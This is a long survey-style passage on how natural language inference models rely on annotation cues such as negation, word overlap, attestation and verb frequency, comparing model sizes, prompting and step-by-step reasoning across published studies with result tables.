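Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers often cite the failures of old, weak models as if they applied to current ones. The main example is a 2017 study that added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages. The best system then scored 39 on one version of the test. BERT-base later scored 64 and XLNet-base 69, yet papers continued to cite the 2017 result as a limitation of deep learning in general. Of ten sampled papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT.

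One of Bowman's cases is a 2020 paper that cited ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that the test examples had been chosen because a model failed on them. Bowman argues that absolute scores on such sets don't measure ability, because anyone could build a test on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model ever makes a mistake. Anyone could do the same to a careful person who sometimes disagrees with the majority label. Bowman leaves open whether these sets can rank models fairly.

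The warning applies to much of the evidence on cues. BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, scored 54.3 percent on revised premises, but we can infer nothing from that score about a decoder a thousand times larger.

### One pair of sizes across several tests

The widest comparison of two model sizes is between the base and large versions of DeBERTa. The misleading-negation scores below come from Izmailov and colleagues, who trained on MultiNLI and may have used a different release of DeBERTa. All the other scores come from Stacey and colleagues, who trained on SNLI. The last column shows how many of the base model's errors the large model removes.

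| Test | DeBERTa-base (%) | DeBERTa-large (%) | Reduction in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6 | 93.1 | 7 |
| SNLI hard subset | at least 77.7 | at least 79.2 | unknown |
| MultiNLI matched | 84.7 | 87.8 | 20 |
| MultiNLI, misleading negation | 80.4 | 81.2 | 4 |
| WANLI | 57.9 | 61.6 | 9 |
| ANLI round 1 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 21 |
| ANLI round 2 | 34.1 | 41.5 | 11 |
| ANLI round 3 | 31.8 | 37.1 | 8 |

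The large model scores higher in every comparison, but its lead ranges from half a point to 13 points. SNLI leaves little room for improvement. If 4 percent of its labels are wrong, more than half of each model's errors there are disagreements with bad labels, and the large model makes about 15 percent fewer of the remaining errors.

The 13-point gain in the first round of ANLI removes the same share of errors as the gain on ordinary MultiNLI examples, so it may reflect general improvement at the task rather than greater robustness. The gain shrinks in the later rounds, where the base model is at chance and annotators wrote the examples to fool RoBERTa, which is more like DeBERTa than BERT is. RoBERTa-large's results show how much the choice of target matters. It ties with DeBERTa-base on SNLI and beats it by about three points in round 1, but trails it by four or five points in rounds 2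 and 3. Comparing RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large on those two rounds would put the larger model at a disadvantage.

Only the negation row isolates a named hypothesis-only cue. It has the smallest reduction in errors, and that reduction could be due to chance. So for this pair of models, the tests with the largest gains give the least evidence about whether size reduces reliance on cues.

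## Prompted models and step-by-step reasoning

Fine-tuning on MultiNLI trains a model on thousands of contradictions that contain a negation word. A prompted model doesn't get this fine-tuning, so it can follow the negation cue only if it learned the association elsewhere, which may have happened in pretraining or in the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. That later training can include NLI datasets that the developer doesn't disclose. The solved examples in a prompt can also contain a cue.

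The hypotheses GPT-4 wrote for Proebsting and Poliak contain many of the same cues as SNLI's, so it clearly has some associations of this kind. But this doesn't show that GPT-4 uses the cues when it judges hypotheses.

### One model before and after fine-tuning

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning, which kept model size constant. They first put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" filling it. They then fine-tuned the model on 512 examples per label in the same format. The Scramble Test, like HANS, contains pairs with high word overlap, and in many of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

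| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) | SNLI (%) | Scramble Test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuned, with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained parameters | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the ordinary task but worse on both challenge sets. On HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, median accuracy fell below 10 percent. RoBERTa-large reaches about 80 percent on HANS after training on all of MultiNLI, so the small fine-tuning sample may explain the low accuracy. Tu and colleagues counted one example in 540 that goes against the overlap shortcut. At that rate, the 1,536 fine-tuning examples would include about three.

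A large prompted model could therefore beat a small fine-tuned one on a cue test simply because nobody fine-tuned it.

### Cues planted in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts to see whether models would use them. In the main task, models labeled reviews as positive or negative after seeing four labeled examples. The researchers added a word such as "movie", or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one of the labels. They then added the same text to test reviews with the other label, so a model that followed the cue would get these reviews wrong.

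The table averages their results over three review datasets.

| Model | Accuracy without the cue (%) | Drop with the word (points) | Drop with the sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT 1.3 billion | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT 2.7 billion | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT 6.7 billion | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT 13 billion | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

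Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in prompts. The two GPT-2 models fit that conclusion, but the four OPT models give it little support. With the sentence shortcut, the OPT models all lose between 30 and 34 points, with no clear pattern by size. Only the largest OPT model stands out with the word shortcut. GPT-2 large also loses more than any OPT model, although it is smaller than all of them.

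GPT-2 base was guessing even without the cue, but that alone doesn't explain its small losses, because a model that guesses can still fall from 50 percent to zero if it follows a misleading cue. On one dataset, the planted sentence cut GPT-2 base's accuracy from 52.4 to 9.9 percent, so even the smallest model could pick up a planted cue.

In a second task, models had to find the name of a film's director in a text, and the cue was a marker on either side of the name. Tang and colleagues report the same trend for this task, but the OPT models show the opposite. When the marker was a word, their drop shrank from 15.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 6.6 at 13 billion.

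In their other experiments, marking one example out of eight was enough to create a cue, and it did more harm than marking half of them. A consistent style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked as a cue. They left out NLI because prompted models were still poor at it.

Cues in prompts can also be more abstract than an added word. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. In all the solved examples, good bets happened to win and bad ones lost. Small models answered the test questions roughly at random, while larger ones picked up the pattern and were consistently wrong when a good bet lost. A small model would have to work out whether the bet won before it could be misled this way.

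### Entailment against negation

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of the negation cue in prompts. They gave GPT-3 models 16 MultiNLI examples labelled "1" or "0", without explaining the task. All the examples labelled "1" were entailments without negation in the hypothesis, and all those labelled "0" were non-entailments with negation. The labels could therefore stand for either entailment or the presence of negation. The test examples separated the two, for instance by including entailments with negated hypotheses.

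They did the same for word overlap, hypothesis length and genre. The table shows the percentage of 1,200 test examples on which each model's answer followed entailment. On the rest, it followed the competing feature, so 50 percent means no preference.

| Competing feature | davinci (%) | text-davinci-002 (%) | text-davinci-002, told to judge entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58.1 | 65.3 | 80.1 |
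| Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 | 70.9 |
| Hypothesis length | 47.7 | 72.7 | 81.6 |
| Genre | 11.5 | 65.9 | 86.1 |

The original GPT-3 model, davinci, usually followed genre or overlap rather than entailment, but it did not usually follow negation. Its 58.1 percent result is close enough to 50 that many of its answers may have been random. The later model, text-davinci-002, was trained to follow instructions and usually followed entailment in every comparison. It did so more often when the prompt described the task. When instructed to look for negation words instead, it followed negation in 63.4 percent of cases.

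The two models differ in training, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of size. Si and colleagues left out smaller models because those models often did no better than chance on tasks like NLI.

### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight chat models on a collection called Shortcut Suite. It starts from 3,000 MultiNLI development examples, balanced across the labels, and covers six shortcuts:

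- Lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent use 3,000 pairs each from HANS.
- Negation adds a clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, extending the stress test by Naik and colleagues.
- Position adds five copies of a clause such as "red is red" at the start or end of one of the sentences.
- Style rewrites the premise in biblical English.

These are the results without solved examples or written reasoning. The three HANS columns give accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, where the shortcut fails.

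| Model | Ordinary (%) | Overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) | Negation (%) | Position (%) | Style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
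| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. In the negation column, GPT-4 lost 31 points and Llama 2 7B only four, which seems to support this, but Llama 2 7B started less than nine points above chance and so had little to lose. As a share of its advantage over guessing, GPT-4 lost 60 percent, Llama 2 7B half, Llama 2 70B about a fifth, and Llama 2 13B nothing. Within the Llama 2 family, then, the two larger models kept more of their advantage than the smallest.

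In Yuan and colleagues' separate test of Llama 3, the comparison between model sizes depends on the measure. With the negated clause, the 8-billion-parameter version lost 10.6 points and the 70-billion version lost 14.8. As a share of each model's advantage over guessing, the losses were almost identical, at 37 and 36 percent.

### Not every added clause is true

Adding a clause leaves the correct label unchanged only if the clause is certain to be true. Yuan and colleagues chose at random among six clauses. The original clause about true and false is certain to be true, as are similar ones about red and green, up and down, and squares and circles. The other two, "and history never change" and "and nothing comes from nothing", are not.

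The clause about history is ungrammatical and isn't a truth of any kind. It appears in about 500 of the 3,000 examples. If a reader thinks the premise leaves the claim about history open, the roughly 167 entailed examples among them become neutral, and the official labels would be wrong for about 6 percent of the test. If the reader thinks the claim is false, both the entailed and the neutral examples, about 333 in total, become contradictions, and the official labels would be wrong for about 11 percent. "Nothing comes from nothing" is a philosophical principle, and these figures would double for a reader who doubts it too.

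The faulty clauses can't account for all of GPT-4's 31-point loss, but they would hurt a model that processed the text carefully more than one that was mostly guessing. They also make GPT-4's errors harder to interpret. It answered "contradiction" more often when the clause was present, as reliance on the negation cue would predict, but it would also do so if it correctly treated the clause as false, since history does change.

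The extra text also matters. Yuan and colleagues inserted five copies of a clause without negation and list GPT-4's accuracy for each position, apparently for prompts that asked for reasoning. GPT-4 scored 71.2 percent with the copies at the end of the hypothesis, compared with 81.3 percent on ordinary examples and 58.3 percent with the negated clause under the same kind of prompt. So about 10 of the 23 points lost with the negated clause could come from the extra text, leaving 13 for negation and the faulty clauses together.

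### Three solved examples

The strongest evidence for the claim about size comes from testing models on HANS with three solved MultiNLI examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy averaged across the three HANS shortcuts, first for entailed pairs and then for non-entailed pairs.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 2 13B (%) | Llama 2 70B (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70.1 / 37.3 | 98.2 / 16.3 | 68.8 / 43.1 | 96.4 / 84.5 |
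| Three examples | 58.6 / 56.0 | 92.4 / 24.3 | 99.8 / 2.8 | 94.0 / 87.5 |
| Reasoning, no examples | 65.8 / 40.7 | 55.4 / 57.7 | 72.0 / 46.6 | 96.0 / 85.1 |
| Reasoning, three examples | 70.9 / 38.2 | 65.7 / 40.3 | 75.0 / 52.9 | 95.1 / 84.7 |

With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs falls from 56 percent to 24 percent and then to 3 percent as model size increases. Without examples, accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with size. The 13-billion-parameter model does worst and the 70-billion-parameter model does best.

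Even the steep fall is mostly a change in how often the models answer "entailment". Scores averaged across the two kinds of pair are 57, 58 and 51 percent for the three sizes, so none could tell the pairs apart much better than chance. The largest gave the same answer for nearly every pair. GPT-4, which is probably larger, scored about 90 percent with every kind of prompt.

The choice of examples in the prompt strongly affects accuracy. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, three MultiNLI examples lowered accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 83.8 to 38.7 percent, while examples from the challenge sets themselves raised it to 90.3 percent. Yuan and colleagues report that results with the challenge-set examples were still worse than results without any. That is true for two groups of non-entailed pairs, but average accuracy on all of HANS was 72 percent with the examples and 63 percent without.

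*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) also found that prompted HANS results depended on the choice of examples and the amount of pretraining as well as model size. Increasing both size and pretraining seemed to help.

### Asking for reasoning

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to write a step-by-step analysis before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary examples, followed by accuracy with the negated clause.

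| Model | No examples (%) | Three examples (%) | Reasoning, no examples (%) | Reasoning, three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 / 54.3 | 83.9 / 49.7 | 81.3 / 58.3 | 83.0 / 67.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2 / 53.1 | 77.9 / 45.6 | 72.7 / 65.2 | 72.4 / 63.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 / 39.8 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 64.7 / 51.5 | 71.7 / 53.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 / 52.4 | 57.8 / 45.2 | 60.3 / 56.6 | 70.9 / 58.5 |
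| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 / 54.6 | 59.1 / 50.3 | 56.3 / 49.2 | 60.6 / 47.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 / 37.7 | 40.2 / 37.0 | 48.0 / 43.8 | 43.8 / 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 / 38.1 | 63.9 / 40.9 | 69.6 / 46.3 | 67.6 / 50.4 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 40.0 / 32.8 | 35.6 / 32.5 | 48.9 / 39.1 | 40.0 / 34.8 |

Without solved examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the negated version by 4 to 12 points in every model except Llama 2 13B. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro became slightly less accurate on the ordinary version, so their gain on the negated version can't be a general improvement at the task. Mistral 7B improved on both versions, but it improved much more on the ordinary one, and the gap between the two doubled.

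The benefit is less clear on HANS. Reasoning raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 41 points, which Yuan and colleagues would count as weaker reliance on shortcuts. But its accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 43 points. The model answered "entailment" less often but got no better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart. Llama 2 70B's average accuracy did improve, from 56 percent to 59 percent, and to 64 percent when the prompt also included solved examples.

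Reasoning may help partly by weakening the influence of the prompt's examples. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) argues that reasoning text separates the examples from the answer and so disrupts learning from them. In its experiments, moving filler reasoning in front of the examples improved performance substantially. The disruption would help when the examples carry a misleading cue. That could explain why Llama 2 70B answered "entailment" to almost every HANS pair after three examples, but not when it also had to reason. No study has tested this explanation on planted cues.

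Written reasoning can also follow the shortcut. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended the bankers, Gemini Pro wrote that the two were syntactically identical and concluded that the hypothesis was true.

Yuan and colleagues scored the models' reasoning for internal contradictions, and most models had contradictions in more than half of their answers. These scores are hard to trust because a separate NLI model checked the reasoning, and it may have treated negation words as signs of contradiction.

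### Reasoning models since 2025

The models in Shortcut Suite reasoned step by step only when prompted to. Newer reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off. Researchers can therefore isolate the effect of reasoning while keeping the model's parameters the same.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on 40 open and seven closed models, but they studied the meaning of "some" and "or" rather than cues. People who hear "Some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence is literally true if they all play. Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both more literally. In Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that went beyond the literal meaning of "some" fell by 28 percentage points. Between the lowest and highest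 reasoning effort, it fell by 21 points in GPT-5 but rose in DeepSeek-V4.

The interpretation of "some" can confound tests of the negation cue in these models. For the premise "Some boys play" and the hypothesis "Not all boys play", the label is entailment on the everyday reading of "some" (some but not all) and neutral on the literal reading (some and possibly all). If a model changes its answer after thinking, it may have changed how it understands "some", and an experimenter could mistake this for a change in how it treats "not".

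The amount of thinking can also matter. Qwen3-8B interpreted "some" less literally with a thinking limit of 128 tokens than without thinking. Its interpretation was more literal than without thinking only when the limit was above 512 tokens.

More reasoning doesn't always protect against misleading features. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict grades from data that included plausible but irrelevant features. Without solved examples, longer reasoning led some models to abandon sensible assumptions and rely on those features, but adding solved examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning did little harm on the tasks from the project behind *Inverse Scaling*, where larger models had done worse. Larger models and longer reasoning can therefore have different weaknesses, though none of these tasks was NLI.

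*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of negation in NLI prompts, tested models without written reasoning. Its premises and hypotheses were simple sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA." If both are negated and describe the same event, the hypothesis is true, so a model that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood would fail. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect whether neither, one or both sentences were negated. Phi-4 Mini was somewhat less accurate on pairs with negation.

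Given three premises, only one of which was relevant, Qwen3-8B was 98.9 percent accurate and Phi-4 Mini was 89.4 percent accurate. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant premise shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant premise. For Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15.

These two models were among the three of seven that passed all the tests. The other four scored below 60 percent when the premise and hypothesis described different events. All seven are similar in size, so the difference must come from something else, such as training. The test sentences are much simpler than MultiNLI's, and a model that handles them correctly could still rely on the cue when the premise is hard to interpret.

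New benchmarks can also contain negation cues. *JustLogic* (2025) has machine-generated arguments, each followed by a statement to label true, false or uncertain. A rule based only on word overlap and negation patterns scores 71.8 percent, higher than seven of the ten models tested. Those seven models can't have been applying the rule consistently, but a model that learned it would appear to reason better than they do.

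The evidence on recent models is incomplete. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 on MultiNLI with the premises removed, while Doan and colleagues tested smaller models on controlled negation. The work on "some" and "or" includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but doesn't measure reliance on cues. Nobody seems to have compared any of these models with thinking on and off on ordinary MultiNLI pairs where negation is misleading. There also seem to be no published results on NLI cues for the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer in late 2026.

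## Subtler cues and biases nobody has named

Most tests check for cues that researchers have already named, such as "never" in the hypothesis or complete word overlap. A larger model could pass these tests by switching to cues that nobody has thought to check. A model with more parameters can represent more features of a sentence, so it may be able to use more cues. For example, it might learn that a vague subject followed by a specific motive usually means neutral, and fall back on that rule when the premise is hard to interpret. A fixed list can miss even simple cues. Nobody would have tested for "swimming in a pool" before Proebsting and Poliak counted the phrases in GPT-4's hypotheses.

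### What an exchange of cues would look like

The argument moves from the claim that larger models can use subtler cues to the claim that they do, and each claim needs its own evidence. If larger models can use subtler cues, larger hypothesis-only classifiers should score higher. The published SNLI scores show little sign of this, but they include no model larger than RoBERTa-large.

To find out whether full-input models do use finer cues, researchers could collect hypotheses that a large hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly and a small one doesn't. They would then rewrite the premises so that the labels change, and test full-input models of several sizes. These invented results show two possible outcomes for the large model:

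| Full-input model | Accuracy where a crude cue misleads (%) | Accuracy where a fine cue misleads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 75 |
| Large, having exchanged one cue for the other | 85 | 65 |
| Large, relying less on both | 85 | 88 |

Tests of named cues measure only the first column, where the two large models look the same. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment.

A few existing results fit the argument. BERT-large and DeBERTa-large do slightly better than their base versions on MultiNLI pairs with misleading negation. But when Elazar and colleagues replaced the premise with a random one, both changed their answers about ten points less often than the base versions did. The large models may rely on other cues in the hypothesis instead of negation, or they may handle unrelated sentences less well.

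### Facts remembered from pretraining

Large decoders do use one hypothesis-only cue that simple classifiers lack, which is whether the hypothesis matches something in their pretraining text. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, by Nick McKenna and colleagues, calls such a hypothesis "attested". Attestation bias is the tendency to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is attested.

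The main experiment used 1,784 pairs from a dataset called Levy/Holt, in which each sentence links the same two things, often by name. Half of the pairs are entailments, and the other half are the same pairs reversed. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the other way round. The experiment had three steps:

1. Show the model the hypothesis without a premise and ask whether it is true, false or unknown. This gives an estimate of whether the hypothesis is attested.
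2. Keep the names in the premise but replace the rest with a random phrase that fits them. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", which no longer entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
3. Compare how often the model still answers "entailment" for attested hypotheses and for the others.

LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to answer wrongly when the hypothesis was attested, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) 2.2 times, and PaLM-540B 2.0 times. GPT-3.5 answered wrongly 41.3 percent of the time when the hypothesis was attested and 18.8 percent when it was not. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these rates slightly, to 39.0 and 17.6 percent, but the ratio stayed at 2.2.

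McKenna and colleagues estimate that in 9.6 percent of the pairs, the random premise entailed the hypothesis by accident. If half of the hypotheses were attested and all the accidental entailments were among them, these could explain 19 of the 22 percentage points between GPT-3.5's two rates. Such an uneven split is unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could still inflate the ratio between the rates.

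The bias also affects scores on the original pairs. The table compares pairs where attestation points to the correct label with pairs where it points to the wrong one. The scores summarise precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. RTE-1 is the first RTE dataset.

| Model | Levy/Holt, attestation helps | Levy/Holt, attestation misleads | RTE-1, attestation helps | RTE-1, attestation misleads |
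|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 perform near chance when the attestation cue points to the wrong label. PaLM's performance drops less than theirs on that dataset and barely drops on RTE-1, so the strength of the bias depends on both the model and the dataset.

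Attestation is a hypothesis-only cue because it doesn't depend on the premise, but models don't learn it from NLI labels as they do annotation artifacts. A bag-of-words classifier trained on SNLI can't use the fact that Google owns YouTube to label a hypothesis, because its training data doesn't include that fact. McKenna and colleagues speculate that a similar effect might have helped Poliak and colleagues' classifiers, but it seems unlikely to have helped much, since those classifiers had no pretraining apart from their word vectors. A pretrained encoder such as BERT could have a weaker form of the bias, because it retains some facts from pretraining.

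The cue depends heavily on names. When the researchers replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", GPT-3.5 classified only two hypotheses as attested. Its recall, the share of true entailments it identified, fell from 92.3 to 75.7 percent. When they used random real names instead, recall was 66.5 percent for rare names and 55.3 percent for common ones, although the correct answers had not changed.

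SNLI's hypotheses describe unnamed people in photographs, so attestation probably has little effect there. A model couldn't have memorised "Nobody is in the corridor" as a fact. Attestation bias supports the general claim that large models have cues of their own, but it is unlikely to be what replaces the negation cue on SNLI.

### Attestation bias and model size

McKenna and colleagues tested only the largest model in each family, so their results can't show whether the bias grows with size. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) still found the bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, which scored about 81 or 82 on the same rescaled measure when attestation agreed with the label, and about zero when it didn't. The paper proposes a method that uses the bias, in which a model rewrites the premise into several attested versions, judges each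 new pair, and combines the answers.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, provide a comparison within one family. A higher score means more attestation bias:

| Model | Original pairs | Random premises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.6 | 19.2 |

The larger model looks more biased than the smaller one on the original pairs, but slightly less biased with random premises. The random-premise comparison is more informative. In the original data, attested hypotheses may be entailed more often than others, so a model that simply judged the pairs more accurately would answer "entailment" more often for attested hypotheses. Random premises remove that link. Still, one pair of models can't establish a trend with size. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also reduced the bias.

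Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned models on machine-generated pairs whose hypotheses are false in reality but follow from their premises. Remembering facts doesn't help with these pairs, so training on them should weaken attestation bias. A later experiment with the same kind of data suggests this training strengthened a different bias.

### Common and rare verbs

That bias concerns word frequency. "Whisper" entails "talk", and "talk" is the more common word. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, so a model could guess "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has a more common verb than the premise. McKenna and colleagues found signs of this too. With random premises and the names masked, the three models they tested wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common wording.

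Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared two sizes of Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning. They split Levy/Holt into pairs where verb frequency predicts the correct label and pairs where it predicts the wrong one. The table gives their scores without the rescaling used above, so guessing scores about 50 on a balanced set.

| Model | Frequency helps | Frequency misleads | Gap |
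|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on false-but-entailed pairs | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned on false-but-entailed pairs | 85.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 72.3 | 58.9 | 13.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger model has a slightly bigger gap. But if guessing scores 50, misleading frequency removes about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's advantage over guessing and 40 percent of the 70-billion-parameter model's. The effect of size is therefore unclear.

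Fine-tuning on the false-but-entailed pairs nearly doubled the smaller model's gap. This is the closest thing in these studies to a model trading one cue for another, and the training data caused it, not model size. In those pairs, the verbs of entailed hypotheses are on average almost six times as common as the verbs of their premises, so data built to make one shortcut useless made another one useful. The gap grew because the smaller model gained almost nothing on the misleading pairs and 11 points on the others. The larger model lost one point on the misleading pairs and gained one on the others.

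The difference in verb frequency is much smaller in MultiNLI, about 5 percent in each direction, and fine-tuning on MultiNLI widened the 8-billion-parameter model's gap by only one point.

Computing the full cue requires both sentences, so it isn't a hypothesis-only cue, but part of it is visible in the hypothesis alone. In Levy/Holt, the verbs in entailed hypotheses are nearly four times as common as those in the other hypotheses. The cue also partly reflects meaning, since replacing a specific word with a more general one often produces an entailed sentence. It is therefore harder to tell whether a model that uses the cue is taking a shortcut.

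### Whether every predictive word is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label, because the rest of the sentence can always change what the word contributes. On this view, any correlation between a single word and a label in a dataset is spurious, whether the word is "nobody", "cat" or "for".

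They model how such words arise in a task with two labels. Suppose that a word is equally likely to go with either label, but writers discard a share *r* of the examples in which it goes with the second. For every 50 examples with the first label, 50 · (1 − r) with the second remain, so:

p(first label | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If writers discard half of those examples, the word predicts the first label two-thirds of the time instead of half. Collecting more data in the same way makes this imbalance easier to detect but doesn't correct it.

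To detect it, Gardner and colleagues count how often a word occurs, *n*, and the proportion of those occurrences that have a given label, p̂. They compare this proportion with p₀, the proportion expected if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 for SNLI:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ · (1 − p₀) / n )

Suppose two words each have the label neutral 40 percent of the time, but one occurs 200 times and the other 2,000 times. The rarer word has a z of 2.0 and the more frequent one has a z of 6.3. Testing all 28,000 words in SNLI at once requires a threshold of about 5, so only the more frequent word counts as an artifact. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used, gives both words the same score. The phrase "nobody is", which has the label contradiction in all 1,784 of its hypotheses, would have a z of about 60.

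Many more words pass this test than researchers had named. "For" and "to" are the words most strongly associated with the neutral label, and "there" and "near" are among the most strongly associated with entailment. But a high z can come from a tiny imbalance in a common word. A word that occurs 100,000 times, with a neutral label 35 percent of the time, has a z of 11 but hardly helps predict the label.

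Weak cues can still matter in combination. If ten independent words each multiply the odds of a label by 1.1, together they multiply them by 2.6, enough to turn an even chance into 72 percent. But adding up evidence from separate words doesn't take a large model. Naive Bayes does this and reaches 64 percent on SNLI's hypotheses. Cues that only a large model could use would have to involve combinations of words or knowledge from pretraining.

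Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the words they had found. For each label, they chose the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They gave each word to a fine-tuned model, once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, with the other sentence empty. In ALBERT-base trained on SNLI, the average probability of the label was higher with the high-z words than with the low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. In RoBERTa-base trained on the much smaller RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

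These results show that models absorb associations far weaker than the one between "nobody" and contradiction. The researchers acknowledge that a one-word input is unlike anything in training, so these associations may not affect answers to normal pairs. Both models are also base-size, so the experiment can't show whether larger models absorb more or fewer of them.

### Words that predict the label and words that determine it

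Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition makes nearly every word spurious, including words a competent reader must use. The paper considers reviews with three parts, such as "the pizza / was / delicious". If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" leaves this review positive, whereas replacing "delicious" or adding "not" changes its sentiment.

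The words "delicious" and "not" would each be uninformative about the label only if half of all positive and half of all negative reviews had a negation. Suppose instead that one in ten reviews of each label has a negation, such as "isn't bad" in a positive review. Then "not" by itself still doesn't predict the label, but a review with "delicious" is positive 90 percent of the time. This correlation arises because people use negation less than half the time, not because of any writer's bias.

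A word can also affect the label without predicting it. If exactly half of the reviews of each kind contain negation, neither word predicts the label, yet changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that separating harmful correlations from legitimate ones requires knowledge of the task, not just counting. Researchers should look for words that predict the label but could be replaced without changing it.

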